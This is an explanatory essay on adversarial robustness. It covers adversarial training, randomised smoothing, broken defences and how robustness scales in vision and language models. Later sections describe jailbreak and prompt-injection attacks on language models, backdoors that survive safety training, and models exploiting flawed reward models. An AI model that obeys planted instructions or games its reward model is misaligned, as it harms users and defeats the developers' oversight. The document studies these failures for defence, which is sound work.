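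The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues used a single large step instead, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of alterations this produced but had no robustness against attacks with several steps. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

With adversarial training, a larger network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. Adversarial training also takes more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

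### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records lower scores when someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model. The table shows four of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. MixedNUTS combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one.

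| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues has the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard, but an attacker can still turn about 20 of every 100 of its answers from right to wrong.

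The robustness scores of adversarially trained networks seem fairly reliable. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and lowered the scores of the top CIFAR-10 models by less than one percentage point.

Some of the remaining errors aren't really errors, because the attack changed the image so that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images and estimated that this was true of about 10% of them. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and changes that fool a robust network often alter something a person can see. The study was small, but it suggests that the highest realistic accuracy on this test is nearer 90% than 100%.

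Robustness is also specific to the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network lost accuracy sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those it had trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models with several ways of measuring the size of a change, and reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when each model is scored on the measure where it does worst.

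### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The best robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one in the table. This understates the accuracy lost through adversarial training, because the robust network is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. These averages are only a rough estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy today, because they include early methods and the ordinary networks were trained with different recipes.

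On some tasks, a classifier can't withstand attacks without losing accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose one cue gives the right label 90% of the time and is too large for an attacker to alter. There are also 10,000 faint cues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Adding up the faint cues gives the right label 99.9% of the time, because their small averages accumulate while the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker who can shift each faint cue by 0.06 can reverse all the averages, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must ignore the faint cues, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

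*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) argues that real networks face a similar trade-off, because the sensitivity that helps them tell classes apart also makes them fragile. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs also suggest a trade-off, since a network that ignores them loses useful information.

The main argument against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and robustness is that people recognise photographs accurately and small changes rarely fool them. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make, some classifier labels every image correctly both before and after the attack. Progress on the leaderboard also shows that the amount of accuracy lost in gaining robustness isn't fixed. Between the networks of Mądry and Bartoldson, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 6.5 points while robust accuracy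 rose by almost 30. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that a change to adversarial training gave a higher average of the two accuracies on CIFAR-100 than nine earlier methods.

For photographs, the trade-off is well established with current training methods, but it has not been shown to be unavoidable. The exception is attacked images that people also misjudge, because there the attacker's changes can move an image from one class to another.

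### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they change the image by less than a certain amount. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with $f$, and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

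Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $f$ gives the top answer with probability at least $p$, no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer, provided $p$ is above ½. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. Length means the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

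For example, let $\sigma=0.5$ and suppose $f$ labels 97.7% of the noisy copies "dog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)\approx2$, the certified radius is $0.5\times2=1$.

This is because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "dog" copies from the rest, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. The boundary is two standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 1. After a move of 0.5, 84% of the copies are still on the "dog" side, and after a move of 1, half are. Cohen and colleagues proved that the share of "dog" copies cannot fall faster than this.

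On ImageNet, a smoothed network with this noise level classified 57% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified radius of at least 1 for 37%. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

A radius of 1 covers only small changes to an image. It allows a thousand pixel values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and changing each by a single step gives a change of length about 1.5, which the certificate doesn't cover. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

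As with other certificates, the certified label can still be wrong, and an attacker can exploit this. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues on certified defences. The attack changes an image by more than the certified radius but keeps it looking natural, so the defence certifies the wrong label.

Certificates can also be wrong, because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predictions without a certificate need far fewer copies, but with 100 copies the system gave no answer for 12% of images, and an attacker can make this happen more often.

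### Why published defences failed

Most published defences used neither adversarial training nor a proof of robustness, and many failed against the next serious attack. Often the defence had hidden the gradient that attackers use to find errors without removing the errors themselves.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack makes no changes to the image. But 100 rounds to 96 and 105 rounds to 112, so raising a pixel from 100 to 105 changes the network's input by 16. The rounding can therefore even help an attacker who knows about it.

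Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven hid the gradient. They defeated rounding and similar steps by applying them normally when computing the network's answer and replacing them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defences that randomly altered the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven failed completely and one failed partly. Adversarial training was one of the two that didn't hide the gradient, and it held up.

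Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. One is that the attack sometimes fails even with no size limit, when it should always succeed because it can replace the whole image. Another is that a single gradient step works better than many.

Testing defences with adaptive attacks became standard after this, but the tests were often not thorough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had all tried adaptive attacks on them. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

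In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a defence published at a top security conference. It had 92% accuracy on normal images, and its accuracy rose when its inventors ran their own attack on it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

### Re-evaluations from 2024 to 2026

A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how much the choice of attack still matters. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, reads a prediction from several layers of one network, and combines the predictions with a rule that discounts extreme votes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, strengthened the attack in stages:

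| Attack | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that takes a plain average of the votes | 32.6% |
| Averaging the gradient over the random noise as well | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The biggest drops came from removing the voting rule while computing the attack and from the final tuning. Zhang and colleagues also checked the original attack separately by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of these examples.

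Attacks need checking too. In an earlier version of this evaluation, a programming error allowed changes up to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. The corrected attack still broke most of the defence.

Purification has a similar history. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean an image before the classifier sees it. The paper that introduced one such defence, DiffPure, reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using the gradient through the whole cleaning process, averaged over its randomness, and got 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% from a later test that held the randomness fixed, which makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in use. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% for two standard purification methods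 under an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes, which the cleaning step doesn't remove. That attack isn't subject to the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so the result isn't comparable with the leaderboard.

Testing a new defence only with old attacks can also make it look better than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that an attack ignoring the cleaning step when computing the gradient works against simple filters, which barely change a normal image, but much less well against diffusion models, which change the image a lot. Someone who tested a diffusion defence only with this attack would overrate it. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an improved purification method whose inventors tested it only with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

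The same problem occurs outside image classification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that simple changes to an attack recovered substantially more of a model's training data, despite defences meant to prevent its reconstruction. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) notes that language model safeguards that withstood a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

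AI systems may reduce the human work needed for adaptive testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences without human help. The best model broke 21% of the real defences. These models were from early 2025, so today's would probably do much better.

### A decoder whose weak point moved

Even when retraining works, the weakness may appear elsewhere. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (Ikeda, 2025) studied a small network that helps correct errors in a quantum computer. Inspecting the computer's stored data directly would disturb it, so the computer makes indirect measurements. The network, called a decoder, uses these measurements to predict whether an error has changed the stored value. Each input had eight bits, from four detectors measured twice.

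Ikeda trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to make the decoder wrongly report an error by flipping as few bits as possible. It succeeded on 91.2% of 9,206 test inputs and needed 1.02 flips on average. Most successful attacks flipped the same bit, the second measurement from one detector.

Ikeda then labelled the attacker's altered inputs "no error", added them to the training data and retrained the decoder. The original attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%, while the decoder's accuracy on normal data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. But a new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, found a different weak point, in another detector's second measurement.

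The gap moved and may also have shrunk, but the paper doesn't give the new attacker's success rate. Some of the successful attacks may not have exposed mistakes. Flipping one of eight bits produces a different measurement record, for which "error" may be the best answer, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Retraining on the label "no error" could then partly teach the decoder to give that answer more often. About 92% of the original data have that label, so a decoder that always gave it would lose little accuracy.

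This decoder has only 256 possible inputs, so one could check them all. KataGo's defenders could not check every Go position, and their retrained networks kept losing to new variants of the ring attack.

### Other options and the causes they address

Adversarial training and smoothing deal mainly with small changes to an input. The other options aim at particular causes.

| Option | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
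|---|---|---|
| Broader data | Regions or combinations that the data leave out | Large gains for some shortcuts; partial gains against attacks |
| Finer labels | A loss that rewards averaging over different things | Proof for small networks; gains on CIFAR-10 and MNIST |
| Varied training opponents | Self-play that never reaches some positions | Clear gains in a smaller AlphaStar experiment |
| Removing superposition | Interference between features | Toy networks |
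| Several unlike models voting | Weaknesses peculiar to one model | Little gain when the models share weaknesses |
| Limiting where a system is used | Any, if one can describe the situation | Individual cases |

More data clearly helps adversarial training. On RobustBench, networks of one architecture reached 60.7% robust accuracy with a million synthetic images and 67.3% with 20 million, although the later images were also of better quality. Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the loss as

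$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to their experiments. More images shrink only the middle term. Better images reduce $B$ and $E$, but even with perfect ones the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

Those synthetic images imitate CIFAR-10, so they add examples in regions it already covers. A wider range of ordinary pictures doesn't seem to be enough either. CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned images, yet Salvatore and colleagues found that the small images it confidently matched to "a photo of a cat" varied in about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats. Extra data work best when they break a known shortcut, as the repainted photographs did for texture, but someone has to identify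 the shortcut first.

Using finer labels requires less knowledge of the failure. Dividing "dog" into breeds may help even if nobody knows which cue the network would otherwise average, as long as the labels follow real differences between the images. Producing varied opponents requires a training scheme that rewards variety. AlphaStar regularly reset its exploiters, whereas each adversary in the Go arms race continued training from the previous one. Removing superposition protected a toy classifier that had one dimension per class, but that method doesn't carry over to a large network with an unknown number of features.

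The benefit of voting depends on how often the models fail together. If three models each get 10% of inputs wrong, the majority is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent and on 10% when they all fail on the same inputs. Using different architectures is not enough, because attacks transfer between architectures trained on the same images. Averaging twelve separately trained networks also barely improved resistance to attacks in Goodfellow and colleagues' tests. Models trained for different tasks may work better, since attacks hardly transferred between them, but an attacker who knows about all the models can attack them together. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, stays robust because one of them is already robust.

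Limiting how a system is used can work even when no one understands why the system fails. In his talk, Carlini advised researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. But a limit can create a new weakness for adversaries to exploit, as KataGo's rule against early passing did. Limits are more dependable when they don't rely on the faulty system to recognise when they apply. For example, a Waymo car could use a clock to follow the Austin school district's request to stay off the road at certain hours, even if it misjudged every bus.

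## Whether more capable systems will still be exploitable

Developers usually make AI systems more capable by using more computation for larger models, longer training or more reasoning before each answer. If this also removed blind spots, developers would need fewer special defences as their systems improved. Several research groups have measured how resistance to attack changes as computation increases, mostly in language models.

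### Model size and the cost of defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied two families of language models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. For most tests they trained the models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Their main attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (short pieces of text) to add to the end of an input.

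Larger models are often more robust, but not reliably so. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round took more. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker inserted the tokens slightly before the end of the text, but no model resisted it reliably when the tokens came at the beginning.

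*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the spam results to estimate how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. For a model with $N$ weights, holding a fixed attack to a 10% success rate took computation roughly proportional to $N^{0.60}$, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The computation used for the models' original training grew in proportion to $N$, so the share needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

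That is encouraging for a developer who knows which attack to expect, since the models faced the same kind of attack in training and in the test. Canale also planted backdoors in five models of different sizes. A defender who knew the trigger could remove a backdoor with at most a few hundred examples, but in four of the five models the backdoor survived safety training that did not target the trigger. Developers face a similar difficulty with any weakness they haven't found.

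Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much computation present methods would need to reach human-level robustness on CIFAR-10, an image classification benchmark. Even with unlimited training images of perfect quality, they would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced graphics processors. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the team's record-setting network, which took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. They conclude that further progress depends on better algorithms and architectures, though better planning also helps a little. One of their networks beat the previous record by about a percentage point with the same training computation and less than a third of the weights.

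### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can also use more computation. Let $D$ be what a defender spends on adversarial training and $A$ what an attacker must then spend to succeed on 2% of inputs. In the spam experiments of Howe and colleagues, the relationship was roughly

$$A\propto D^{s},$$

with $s$ below 1 at every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides spent four times as much, the attacker would succeed more often than before.

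This compares how fast each side's compute must grow, not how much each side uses in total. The defender trains the model once, whereas the attacker has to spend compute on every input. Attacking larger models also took more compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. None of their models was large enough to show this happening.

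An attacker can also choose a method that needs less computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation needed to make language models comply with half of a set of harmful requests. A model with 7 billion weights took 20 times as much as a related one with 0.5 billion when the attack used gradients, but only 2.8 times as much when a simple attack did not. Much of the twentyfold increase arose because the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation to run. The smaller increase matters more for security because it applies to the working attack that needs the least computation.

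More capable attackers also do better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairs of language models in which one tried to talk the other into breaking its rules. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. Targets with higher scores resisted better, and the success rate fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's.

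On this evidence, a person working without AI assistance will find each new generation of models harder to manipulate, but someone using an equally capable model may not, because the capability gap between attacker and target stays the same. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training matters as well as capability. The attackers used only messages that a human tester might write, so the trend may not hold for attacks that use gradients.

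### Thinking time as a defence

Current language models can also reason at length before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether this protects them from attacks. In one task, o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage written by an attacker. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also protected against instructions planted in web pages.

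The models had not been trained against these attacks. Longer reasoning also improves their ordinary answers, so this defence avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training.

Longer reasoning worked much less well when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers who wanted harmful information could often rephrase a request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and longer reasoning did little to stop them. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting, about 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest.

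Altered images were another weak point. OpenAI tested pictures designed to mislead a different company's model, and the most reasoning it tried reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps only if the model still perceives the input well enough to reason about it. When they gave an open model an altered image of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, it reasoned that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer. After adversarial training of the part that processes images, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. Across the whole test, extra reasoning added little robustness before this training and much more after it.

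Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit for smaller open models. The model QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time when it could reason for 100 tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000. But reasoning can also reveal things. If each token had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of exposing a secret, the chance of exposing it somewhere would be

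$$1-0.9999^{100}\approx1\%\quad\text{after 100 tokens, and}\quad 1-0.9999^{16{,}000}\approx80\%\quad\text{after 16,000.}$$

When Wu and colleagues counted unsafe text anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This matters more if attackers can see the reasoning or if the model can act on it before giving its final answer.

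### The argument that capable agents leave no openings

These experiments cover particular models and attacks. There is also a more general argument that a sufficiently capable agent would have no exploitable weaknesses, because they would harm it and it would remove them. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs this argument from work by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then criticises it.

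It relies on expected utility, which scores an action by how good its possible outcomes are and how likely the agent thinks they are:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s Cr(s)\,U(s_a).$$

Here $Cr(s)$ is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the value it places on the result of action $a$ in that state. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss.
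2. Capable agents avoid sure losses of this kind.
3. Therefore capable agents behave as if they maximise expected utility.

The standard example of such a series is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple. It now has the apple it started with and three fewer pennies, and the trader can begin again. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the carrot would have to be worth both more and less than the apple.

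Bales first objects that money pumps don't support all of expected utility theory. The theory also requires continuity, which rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and the same penny if the risk were one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss. A defender of the argument can drop continuity or adopt it as a simplifying assumption, and Bales thinks the second option is worth taking seriously.

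The second premise matters more for blind spots. Immunity to money pumps is useful only if somebody knows about the agent's inconsistent preferences and can exploit them. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into other skills, and full consistency can take an impossible amount of computation. Bales points out that successful companies let their boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce the same cycle as in the fruit example. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent.

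The best reply is to weaken the premise to say that competition and training may push capable agents towards consistency, especially in situations that they often meet and where others are likely to exploit them. Bales accepts a version of this claim. But it gives little reassurance about blind spots, which often lie in situations that training rarely covers.

Bales's last objection is that the conclusion rules out almost no behaviour. The fruit trader could be described as wanting a banana first, a carrot second and an apple third, and as willing to pay for each. Under that description, it got everything it wanted and maximised expected utility. The argument becomes informative only if one first restricts what the agent can value, for example to simple goals, which requires already knowing something about the agent.

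Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not rule out blind spots, because it concerns the consistency of an agent's preferences, and an agent with consistent preferences can still hold false beliefs. Suppose a game program values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and estimates a 99% chance of winning after one move and 97% after another. By choosing the first move, it maximises expected utility according to its own estimates. If those estimates are badly wrong, as KataGo's were for rings of stones, it can lose nearly every time to an opponent who knows about the mistake.

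### The Achilles heel hypothesis

In contrast, Stephen Casper's *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* proposes that an agent can be highly successful at pursuing its goals and still make terrible decisions when an adversary sets up the right situation. The paper calls such a fault an "Achilles heel" and defines it as one that causes irrational choices in adversarial situations but not in normal ones, could be introduced into a system, and persists over time. It discusses eight candidates drawn from dilemmas and paradoxes in decision theory.

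A small change to the fruit trader example shows how the conditions can all hold at once. Suppose the agent's preferences are circular only for three rare minerals that nobody normally offers it. It can then trade successfully for years, and nothing in its ordinary experience will correct the fault. Someone who learns of the fault and owns some of each mineral can take the agent's money a penny at a time. The fault could have been introduced by someone who trained the agent on chosen examples.

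The example shows that a very successful system can have a lasting weakness, but not how common such weaknesses will be. KataGo is a real case in one narrow domain, though its weakness seems to have arisen without anyone introducing it. Persistence is the hardest condition to judge for future systems. An agent that could inspect and retrain itself might remove an Achilles heel after its first loss, but it would have to recognise what had gone wrong, and fixing one instance may leave close variants in place.

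### Systems trained against a flawed judge

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance even as systems become very capable. It is most concerned about systems that help train or check others, particularly learned reward models. A weakness in one of these can also affect the training of another system.

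Developers build a reward model by collecting people's judgements of a language model's answers and training a second network to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This can go wrong even if the language model has no intention to deceive, because training reinforces any answer the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

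Suppose a reward model gives good answers at most 10 points, but one answer in a thousand is a bad one that receives 12. Among randomly chosen answers, the fault appears 0.1% of the time. If a developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is

$$1-0.999^n,$$

which is about 1% for 10 answers and 63% for 1,000. The reward model's average accuracy has not changed, but selection has concentrated on its errors. Training goes further, because it makes the language model produce such answers more often.

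Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. If $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original and $r$ the reward model's score, they maximise

$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term measures how much the probabilities of answers have changed, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the model away from strange answers that the judge wrongly scores highly, but it also limits how much the model can improve. The penalty is necessary because, as FAR.AI notes, reward models give high scores to gibberish even when developers keep updating them.

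Human feedback during training can correct the judge if people notice the problem in time and aren't fooled themselves. Training a model to imitate human examples is less risky because it doesn't reward the model for finding a judge's errors, but it can't take the model much beyond human ability.

Larger reward models are not always harder to fool, and some are easier. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three strong reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust, and an attack that inserts sentences into the text worked better as model size increased. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

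### Whether capability and robustness rise together

FAR.AI also considers the opposing view, that current systems are easy to exploit because they are less competent than they appear. For instance, a network that recognises dogs by their texture has learned a poor concept of a dog. On this view, a system that had learned its task better would make fewer such mistakes, so systems would become more robust as they became more capable.

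The results from Panfilov and colleagues are the best evidence that robustness rises with capability, and the OpenAI study supports this for tasks with clear rules. But the two don't always rise together. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one language model after successive stages of fine-tuning. Their simple attack succeeded within ten tries on 50% of harmful requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third, even though the later stages were supposed to improve the model.

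To judge whether more capable systems will still be exploitable, FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and ordinary performance improve. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and Bartoldson allow a rough comparison, and the result depends on the measure. From the first to the second, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points under attack and about 7 on unaltered images, which suggests that robustness is catching up. But the error rate roughly halved in both cases, from 56% to 26% under attack and from 12.9% to 6.3% on unaltered images, so it was still about four times as high under attack. Language models show a similar lag without any attacker, in the gap between one-try accuracy and the reliability floor.

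In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remained. These estimates are personal judgements that predate all the scaling studies of language models described here.

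FAR.AI's main historical reason for hope is cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades before designers produced some that have withstood attack since 2001. But cryptographers can define exactly what it means to break a cipher, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a wrong answer to a request for advice or a wrong label for a photograph of a dog. Designers of AI systems therefore have a less precise goal.
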